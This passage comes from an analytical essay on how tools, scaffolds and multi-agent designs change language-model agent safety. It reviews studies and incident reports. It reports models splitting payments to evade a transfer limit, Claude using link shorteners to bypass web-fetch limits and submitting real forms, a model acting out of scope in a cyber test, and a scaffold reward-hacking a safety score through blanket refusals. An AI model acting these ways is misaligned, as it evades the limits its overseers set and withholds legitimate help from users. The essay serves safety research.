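The information bound suggests why this could help so much. A designer who fixes the reward in advance has to cover about a million possibilities, because no one yet knows which will be attainable. Once the agent has learned about its environment, the designer has to judge only the attainable ones. In the simplest version of the model, this reduces the minimum information needed from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

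That figure is a minimum for an idealised case. Marklund and colleagues have not proved that learning during use prevents catastrophes, and they leave the conditions under which it would for future work. The agent would have to describe its options accurately, and the designer would have to recognise a bad one before the agent carried it out. In the grid example, feedback after a blackout would come too late. The agent would have to ask before loosening the safety thresholds, and an agent that is confident in its faulty reward has no reason to ask.

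## The same language model with and without tools and scaffolds

Taking a tool away from a language model has a predictable effect, but what the model will do with a new tool is harder to predict. Researchers can change a scaffold without retraining the model, so they can compare the same model with and without a tool and attribute any difference in behaviour to the agent's form.

### Giving a model the power to pay

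Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, on a simulated bank ledger. The rules forbade any single transfer above $1,000, as well as splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests and rules under three conditions. In the first, it could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the simulator let forbidden transfers through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the simulator blocked forbidden transfers.

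Some requests were plain. Others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic first, claimed administrative authority, or described an emergency. With 50 requests of each kind, three conditions and two models, the experiment had 1,500 runs but only about 250 different requests.

The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when it had the tool, and how often its written reply broke the rules when it did not have the tool.

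| Request | Llama 3.1, tool | Llama 3.1, text only | Mistral 7B, tool | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | 0% | none reported |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 0% | 76% | none reported |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 0% | 57% | 18% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 0% | 18% | 18% |

One request was for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. Without the tool, the model refused and cited the limit. With the unblocked tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, which kept each transfer within the limit but broke the rule against splitting. With the blocked tool, it tried to send the whole $2,000 at once. The first transfer should have been the same in both tool conditions, because the researchers switched off random sampling and gave the model the same information. The two conditions may therefore have differed in some other way.

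### What the payment figures can show

A model without a transfer tool cannot make forbidden transfers, so a more informative comparison is between what it writes without the tool and what it does with it. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in writing but often broke them with the tool. Mistral's violation rate rose from 18% in writing to 57% with the tool on requests with arithmetic, but was 18% in both conditions in emergencies. Mistral's written violations contradict the paper's abstract, which reports perfect compliance by both models in the text-only condition.

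Even Llama's results have more than one possible explanation. Some of the violations that followed arithmetic may have been miscalculations. A useful control would be to ask a model without the tool to write out the transfer command it would send. If it wrote forbidden commands just as often, the cause would be the switch from giving a reply to writing a command, rather than the power to move money.

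Llama's rate also ranged from 12% to 85% across kinds of request, even though the tool was the same for all of them, so wording had a large effect. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Mistral 7B from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

Yu and colleagues were right to count attempts separately from completed transfers. Let $a$ be the share of requests on which an agent attempts a forbidden action, and $s$ the share of those attempts that succeed. The rate of completed violations is

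$$h = a \times s.$$

Removing the tool makes $s$ zero and hides $a$. Blocking forbidden transfers also lowers $s$, but the attempts remain visible. For example, if an agent attempts a forbidden transfer on 85% of requests and a block stops 99% of attempts, about 8.5 transfers get through per 1,000 requests. An agent that made the attempt on only 0.85% of requests would complete just as many without a block. The two agents look equally safe if we count only completed transfers, but if the block failed, the first would complete 100 times as many as the second.

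For Llama's requests with arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report attempts in 82% of cases and completed violations in 41%. They take this as evidence that enforcement stopped about half of the attempts. But they also say the 41% comes from runs in which nothing was blocked, so enforcement can't explain the lower figure. A simpler explanation is that both percentages are out of the same 100 runs, 50 with a block and 50 without. If the model made 41 attempts in each group, there would be 82 attempts and 41 completed violations, and the gap would show only that half the runs had a block.

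### Reorganising how a model answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average in a larger experiment with 60,112 scored answers. The experiment covered six models available in February 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4. The questions came from four benchmarks, which test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, appropriate refusals, and sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it).

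The models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for errors, bias and sycophancy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

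| Scaffold | Answers scored as safe |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Map-reduce, one of the four arrangements, still lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Each answer is scored only as safe or unsafe, so most of the variation lies between individual answers, and a fall of this size under one arrangement can account for only about half a percent of it.

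The averages also hide larger changes. The critic scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer, and raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose passage leaves the answer open. A follow-up experiment suggests that the instructions in the prompts mattered more than the number of steps. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Mild instructions changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points in every model, but insistent warnings about bias lowered it by 2 to 22 points. The warnings made models more likely to reply that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage contained it.

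### Why splitting up a question lowered the score

Map-reduce lowered scores most on the benchmark of common misconceptions, where the share of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. It lowered the bias score by about 8 points, hardly changed the average sycophancy score, and raised the refusal score by 8.4 points. The refusal score rose partly because the models answered more requests of every kind. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4 also refused fewer dangerous ones, with its refusal rate for those falling from 94.4% to 83.2%.

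The bias and misconception questions are multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it wrote sub-questions. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, Gringras found answer options in half of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for sub-questions. The final call had the options again, but the answers it combined came mostly from calls without them.

Gringras tested whether this explained the loss by putting the options back into every sub-question prompt. The table shows the number of acceptable answers to the same 200 questions, half on bias and half on misconceptions.

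| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers across the five models, or about 60%. It recovered nearly all of Opus's loss and none of Llama's. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, so the instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

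This part of the fall therefore comes mostly from lost information, like moving a robot's sensor to a place where it detects less. A company using this scaffold would still get the worse answers, but it could fix much of the problem by passing on the missing text, without retraining the model.

The way researchers score a model can matter as much as the scaffold. In a smaller experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. Open-ended scores were about 5 points higher for bias and 20 points higher for sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build much of the testing software. Excluding Opus's answers reduces the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

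### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, but the average across five models changed by only 0.4 points. An automated search over scaffolds that used only the average would have missed both effects.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions, only some of which repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the user's view.

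| Model | Direct | Map-reduce, all questions | User's views left out | User's views repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Opus repeated the user's views in 50.4% of cases and Llama in 25.8%. If Opus had repeated them as rarely as Llama, and its rates of resistance with and without repetition had stayed the same, it would have scored about 39%. That is still 10 points below its direct score, so the difference in frequency can explain only part of its drop. The comparison is also correlational, since the models determined which questions fell into which group. Questions where a user's views are hard to leave out may be more likely to lead to sycophancy whether or not the model repeats those views.

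### Why the two results are compatible

The payment experiment found increases of up to 85 points, while two of Gringras's three scaffolds changed the average by less than 1 point. The difference makes sense given what each study added to the model. Yu and colleagues let the model move money and counted forbidden transfers. Gringras mostly rearranged the steps between a question and an answer. ReAct did provide tools, which the models used in about a quarter of the runs, but a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search leave little room for misuse. Gringras's results therefore do not show that giving a model more powerful tools is safe.

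Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare model's answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave, because the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interaction with their surroundings, and internal processing. For example, a questionnaire might describe a model that learns it will be replaced and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A deployed agent might find the same news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself. They concede that their case is preliminary and that the question remains empirical.

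Their list helps distinguish the two experiments. Map-reduce changed the model's input at each step, while the transfer tool changed what its output could do. To test whether these effects interact, researchers could run the payment requests with and without map-reduce, and with either the transfer tool or a calculator, asking for a written decision each time.

### Dividing a job among nine agents

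Teams of agents combine the two kinds of change, because the agents can act on files and each works on only part of a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. In each comparison, every agent ran on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

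In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and an untreated case is fatal. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a program that keeps to the budget can treat at most 14. The agents therefore could not meet both requirements.

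With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern changed in a second task, so a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on another. In this task, a news recommender had to limit misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

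These scores measure a choice between conflicting goals. The researchers assume that the single agent's choice is the intended one, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal. But a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score at four times the permitted cost.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. A coder can finish its own module correctly without running the whole program, or see the program fail and treat fixing it as another coder's job. Staying within an assigned task is often the right behaviour for an agent, but here it meant that no agent checked the result.

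A language model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether anyone in each run had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on sepsis. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, a reduction of 84%. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. In the news task, controlling for the same behaviours reduced the difference by only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

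The researchers then tried several changes to the team. A safety lead is a coder whom the manager makes responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. A safety document states the system's safety requirements, and the manager writes it before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
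|---|---|---|
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Lead and document | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |

The lead and document together were the most reliable change, though in the news task they only narrowed the gap for Opus 4.6. Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably help either.

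The lead gained a duty and permission but no new technical power, since all the coders already had tools for editing files in a shared workspace. This result differs from the payment experiment because the team's behaviour moved towards the researchers' safety goal while its tools stayed the same. The researchers infer that the document made the coders' own decisions more cautious, as it did not lead to more testing or more discoveries of harm.

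Extra caution could make any team look safer, so the researchers also tested a single agent with an added reminder that it was responsible for safety. On the sepsis task, teams with both the lead and the document scored near the top of the range between the single agent's scores with and without the reminder. The method also worked for writing consulting proposals. Another model judged the proposals from Opus 4.1 teams to be less ethical than a single agent's, but more ethical than the single agent's when the teams had an independent ethics lead. All the models in the study are from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether teams of other models would respond the same way.

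### Cutting off the internet

Developers also restrict what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and accessed data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

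The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar change to its cybersecurity tests, where internet access used to be standard. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic normally applies to its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

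Limiting a model's internet access without cutting it off can leave ways around the limits. In some of the October cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Cutting the connection closes that route and all the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a less drastic measure, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This keeps a record of what the model tried to do, but it works only if the classifier detects the attempt.

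In the notation used for the payment tool, suspending access makes $s$ zero for real websites during these evaluations. The number of improper forms that reach an agency from the evaluations should therefore fall to zero, whether or not the model has become more careful. Tests without a live connection also can't show how the model behaves on the real web, where many customers will use it. If the model behaves the same way in a realistic copy of the web, developers could use the copy to keep counting attempts without putting anyone at risk.

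## Searching for scaffolds that are both capable and safe

People designed all the scaffolds compared in the previous section, but a program can also search for scaffolds, much as DERL searched for robot bodies. A search that selects only for performance on ordinary tasks doesn't measure how the agent responds to harmful requests. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) added safety as a second score. All its scaffolds used the same language model, GPT-4o mini, so the search changed only the agent's form.

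### One generation of the search

Each scaffold is a short program that sends text to several copies of the model and combines their replies. AgentBreeder starts with seven hand-designed scaffolds. In the simplest, one copy reasons step by step and then answers. In others, several copies debate the question, or a copy criticises and revises its own answer. A generation then has four steps:

1. The program scores each new scaffold on capability and safety. The safety test consists of harmful requests worded to get past a model's defences, and another language model judges whether each response is safe.
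2. It groups similar designs. A separate model turns each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers, and scaffolds with similar lists go into the same group.
3. Within each group, it keeps the scaffolds that no rival beats on both scores.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new scaffolds, either by changing one of the survivors or by combining two. Changes are twice as likely as combinations.

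For each change, the program picks an instruction at random from a list. Some instructions are meant to improve capability, such as turning a supporter in a debate into a sceptic. Others are meant to improve safety, such as adding an agent that checks decisions for ethical problems.

Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, each for 20 generations and with a different capability test. DROP has questions about passages of text, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The three runs and their evaluation cost about $600. The search also has a mode that rewards unsafe responses instead of safe ones, intended for finding weaknesses.

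### The Pareto front

With two scores, there may be no single best scaffold. Write $C(s)$ for the capability of scaffold $s$ and $S(s)$ for its safety. Scaffold $s'$ beats scaffold $s$ if

$$C(s') \ge C(s) \quad\text{and}\quad S(s') \ge S(s),$$

and at least one of the two is strictly greater. The scaffolds that no other scaffold beats form the Pareto front. Three of the starting scaffolds show how this works.

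| Starting scaffold | DROP | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons step by step | 66.6 | 29.2 |
| Works out a general principle first | 71.4 | 40.8 |
| Collects varied answers first | 78.0 | 25.8 |

The second scaffold beats the first on both scores. Of the second and third, one is safer and the other more capable, so neither beats the other on both scores, and these two form the front. AgentBreeder finds a separate front for each group, so the step-by-step scaffold would survive if it were the only one of its kind. This keeps the population varied, as LOKI's clusters did for robot bodies.

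The Pareto front does not specify how much capability to give up for safety. The safest scaffold stays on it unless another is equally safe and more capable. A useless scaffold that refused every request would therefore be hard to eliminate.

### Where the 79.4% gain comes from

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, which Gringras cites as evidence that scaffold design matters for safety. Rosser and Foerster chose one scaffold from each run by the sum of its capability and safety scores, after excluding any that had exploited the safety test. The table also includes a helpfulness score from TruthfulQA, a test of questions people often get wrong. The "best starting score" rows take the highest score on each measure, so they combine scores from different scaffolds.

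| Run | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Best starting score | 78.0 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| DROP | Most capable found | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP | Selected (also the safest) | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Best starting score | 81.6 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| MMLU | Most capable found | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| MMLU | Selected (also the safest) | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
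| GPQA | Best starting score | 32.4 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| GPQA | Most capable found | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA | Safest found | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA | Selected | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The three selected scaffolds scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2 on safety, compared with 40.8 for the safest starting scaffold. The average relative gain is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{86.0}{40.8} + \frac{84.4}{40.8} + \frac{49.2}{40.8}\right) - 1 \approx 0.794.$$

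Nearly all of this comes from the DROP and MMLU runs, where safety roughly doubled. In the GPQA run, safety rose by 8.4 points, and the two scores' margins of error overlap.

According to the paper's abstract, capability stayed the same or improved, but the scaffold selected in the DROP run scored 62.0 on that test, 16 points below the best starting scaffold and lower than six of the seven. In the MMLU run, capability did not fall, but helpfulness dropped by about 11 points. The largest capability gain that Rosser and Foerster report, 21% on GPQA, came from the most capable scaffold in that run, which scored only 57.6 on helpfulness and was not the one they selected. The most capable scaffold in the DROP run did slightly better than every starting scaffold on all three measures, but its safety score was only 5.6 points above the best of them.

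Some scaffolds also became safer without any selection for safety. Rosser and Foerster tested three scaffolds that an earlier system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), had found by searching for capability alone, and these scored between 57.0 and 76.4 on safety. The ADAS scaffold for GPQA scored 61.0 on safety, compared with 49.2 for the one Rosser and Foerster selected, and did about as well on GPQA itself (37.4 against 36.8). They do not report the ADAS scaffold's helpfulness, so it may have refused too much. In the other two runs, the selected scaffolds were safer than any found by searching for capability alone, and on DROP the difference was large.

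Rosser and Foerster conclude that searching for both safety and capability also produces more capable scaffolds than searching for capability alone, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, repeats this conclusion. The evidence is mixed. On DROP, the best scaffold from the two-goal search scored 79.0, compared with 72.3 for the best from their capability-only search. On MMLU the difference was within the margin of error, and on GPQA the capability-only search did better, with 41.2 against 39.2.

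### The scaffold that refused to answer

The safest scaffold in the GPQA run scored 95.2 on safety and did about as well on GPQA as the starting designs. But it scored only 49.6 on helpfulness, because it gave a stock refusal to questions outside its subject. These refusals didn't lower its other two scores, since a refusal always passed the safety test and the scaffold still answered the multiple-choice science questions used to measure capability.

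One of the safety instructions given to Claude may have helped the search find this trick. It suggested a fail-safe that returns a default answer when it detects harmful content. If such a fail-safe is triggered too easily, the scaffold refuses to answer almost anything.

The helpfulness score exposed the problem because it was not used to guide the search. It served as a rough measure of the true reward, since TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, not whether they are helpful. Rosser and Foerster treated such scaffolds as reward hacking and excluded them from their headline result. Including this one would have raised the average safety gain from 79.4% to about 117%.

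Adding helpfulness to the total would not have excluded the refusing scaffold, whose three scores add up to 176.0, compared with 172.8 for the scaffold that Rosser and Foerster selected. Making helpfulness a third score on the Pareto front would not have removed it either, because a scaffold that no rival beats on two scores remains unbeaten when a third is added, unless a rival ties with it on the first two.

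### Setting a minimum for usefulness

A search can exclude such scaffolds by setting a minimum standard for usefulness. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for scaffolds that protect an agent from hostile instructions in the emails, web pages and documents it reads. They generated new designs only from those that kept at least 80% of the starting scaffold's successes on every measure of usefulness. AgentBreeder's refusing scaffold would have failed this test, because its helpfulness was 57% of the step-by-step scaffold's.

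With GPT-4o mini, the scaffold found by the search cut successful attacks from 282 to 17 out of 560 and raised the number of tasks completed under attack from 202 to 219. CaMeL, a published defence, stopped all 560 attacks but completed none of the tasks. These figures come from the same benchmark that guided the search, so they may overstate how well the scaffold would do elsewhere. The scaffold also worked with a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without further changes.

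*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) searches for better scaffolds by editing a scaffold's main instructions, safety rules, record of past failures, and policy on tools. It combines a usefulness requirement with a check that rejects any proposed change that removes capabilities unnecessarily or improves safety only superficially.

| Scaffold | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
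| No defence | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| Hand-written starting design | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| Design after the search | 5.5% | 47.6% |

The hand-written design produced most of the safety gain but made the agent somewhat less useful. The search improved safety a little further, but it mainly made the protected agent more useful than the unprotected one.

### Planning for one agent to turn hostile

AgentBreeder tests scaffolds in which every agent follows its instructions. In a team of agents, one may make a serious mistake or come under an attacker's control. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, designed teams to stay safe in that case. Their search can change the agents, their tools and which agents can communicate with each other. Writing $Q(a)$ for the quality of team $a$'s ordinary work and $S(a')$ for the safety of its actions when one agent is hostile, the objective is

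$$\max_a \left[\,Q(a) + \eta \min_{a' \in N(a)} S(a')\,\right].$$

Here $N(a)$ contains every version of the team with one agent's instructions replaced by hostile ones, and $\eta$ is the weight on safety, which the researchers set to 1. The designer therefore gets credit only for the team's worst-case safety.

No one can test every possible set of hostile instructions, so a second language model searches for the most damaging ones. It makes 25 attempts against each design, and the designing model uses the five worst results to plan its next change. The second model may miss the most damaging instructions, so the measured safety is probably too high.

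The search ran for 25 generations in each of several simulated workplaces. Language models rated quality and safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The table shows the average safety rating in the five worst cases found.

| Task | Starting team, no hostile agent | Starting team, one hostile agent | MaMa's team, one hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
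| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The starting teams already had common safeguards, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. MaMa often added agents to review or oversee the others. In many of its designs, an important action requires one agent to request it, another to draft it, and a third to approve it. Agents also watch for each other's mistakes and try to correct them. For example, if a hostile agent sends spam, the others notice and send an apology.

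Nöther and colleagues compared MaMa's teams with teams from a version of the search that considered only quality. MaMa's teams were much safer in all six environments tested, including two from another benchmark. They lost little quality, and in some environments they did better work than the other teams. One reason may be that a reviewer that looks for harmful actions also catches ordinary errors, though the researchers did not test this.

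The teams also did well against attacks that were not used in the search. When hostile instructions reached the personal assistant through a tool, they succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the starting team. In the coding task, however, MaMa's team did no better than a simple defence that marks which text is data. Most teams stayed fairly safe with up to three hostile agents, but safety fell sharply once the attacker controlled more than half the team.

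Designing for three hostile agents from the start was less successful than designing for one. It lowered quality in all four workplaces and raised safety in only two. The personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5 while its safety rose from 4.0 to 4.2, for a total of 5.7. A team that did nothing would presumably score 1 for quality and 5 for safety, for a total of 6. Adding the two scores can therefore favor useless designs, as AgentBreeder's front can, though the teams designed for one hostile agent all score well above 6.

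### Correct answers under attack

Resistance to attack can also mean that an agent still gets its work right. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRAS*, trained a small network to assemble scaffolds from standard parts, such as a reasoning step, a filter or a vote between agents. Its reward for a scaffold is

$$R = \alpha u + \rho r_{\text{ext}} + \eta r_{\text{int}} - \beta c,$$

where $u$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the running cost. The terms $r_{\text{ext}}$ and $r_{\text{int}}$ fall as a monitoring model finds more signs of outside interference or internal failure. The other letters are fixed weights.

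Average accuracy across four benchmarks fell 2.13 points under attack, from 74.27% to 72.14%. AFlow, a search method that does not include robustness in this way, lost 14.26 points, and another, MaAS, lost 18.43. The smallest loss among the other methods was 5.47 points.

The monitoring model also writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong, which guides later designs. Without these diagnoses, accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.35% to 71.90% under attack and from 83.01% to 78.43% without attacks. But the scaffolds became overcautious and less accurate when Yue and colleagues put too much emphasis on failures by increasing the weights on $r_{\text{ext}}$ and $r_{\text{int}}$.

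A scaffold cannot do well on this measure by refusing, because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. But the measure covers only part of what people mean by safety, since an agent that answered correctly while leaking private data would count as a complete success.

### Fitting the scaffold to the model

The best scaffold may depend on the model inside it, just as the best reward for a robot can depend on its body. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, searched for a scaffold separately for each combination of five models and three kinds of work (finance, telecoms and file management). On average, the share of harmful user requests that succeeded fell from 50.9% to 12.6%. For hostile instructions hidden in other material, the share fell from 40.4% to 7.4%. The agents completed 79.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 83.1%.

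Claude Sonnet 4.6 already resisted most attacks, so its file-management scaffold relied mainly on a reminder and on checks by a second copy of the model. GLM-5 was easier to mislead, and its scaffold added fixed rules that block dangerous commands regardless of the model's output. The search also removed defences that did not help, such as a general safety instruction in one telecoms scaffold, which lowered usefulness by 10 points and stopped no attacks that other checks had missed. When DeepSeek V4-Flash managed files, however, 74.3% of harmful requests still succeeded, one of the failures that the averages obscure.

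A search can also overfit to its test tasks. To prevent this, Li and colleagues had a separate model review each scaffold without seeing the test tasks and reject rules that depended on incidental details, such as a particular file name. Without this reviewer, the winning scaffolds did at least as well on the tasks used in the search, but their score (usefulness minus successful attacks) was 19.5 points lower on average on new tasks. This failure is different from refusing to answer, and a minimum standard for usefulness on the search tasks would not reveal it.

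*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model as well as the scaffold. It first edits the scaffold's safety instructions and its library of reusable procedures, one part at a time, while the model stays fixed. It keeps an edit only if the average reward rises and neither safety nor ordinary performance gets worse. It then trains the model to use the new scaffold. On ordinary tasks, the training reward depends only on completing the task, so refusing earns no reward.

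For a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the share of successful attacks on one benchmark fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks rose from 59.79% to 61.86%. On a separate set of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 29% to 84%. Mao and colleagues write their objective as a search over model and scaffold together but improve the two in turn, so their method could miss a better pair that requires changing both at once, which is what the designer of the cleaning robot did.

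## Coding agents that redesign their own tools

In the searches described so far, a separate program or model wrote each new scaffold. A coding agent can write its own, because its scaffold is software and the agent's job is to edit software. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, so the DGM makes a change first and then tests the result on programming tasks.

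### How the agents edit themselves

Each agent in the DGM is a Python program built around a language model. The model's weights never change, so the search covers only the prompts, tools and workflow. The first agent had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only overwrite whole files.

The DGM keeps an archive of working agents, which at first contains only this one. An iteration has four steps:

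1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, along with the task's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. On one benchmark, about half of the new agents could.

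Parents are drawn at random, with a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The agents cannot edit this rule or the rest of the search loop.

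### Results with the models of 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported faults in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The starting agent solved 14.2% of tasks on the full Polyglot benchmark, and the best evolved agent solved 30.7%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, which overstated its performance on the full benchmark.

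The table compares the DGM with simpler versions of the search, using the 50-task subset for Polyglot.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

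On SWE-bench, the DGM gained 30 points, and the version in which the first agent made every edit gained 19. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on agents getting better at editing themselves. Part of the DGM's lead may also come from extra testing, since its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for that version and the one without an archive. The archive mattered because the best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded those ancestors, as many robot searches discard promising bodies.

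The agents made ordinary engineering changes to their tools. They learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one.

To see whether these changes were useful more widely, Zhang and colleagues put other models inside the finished scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Model during the search | New model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
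|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

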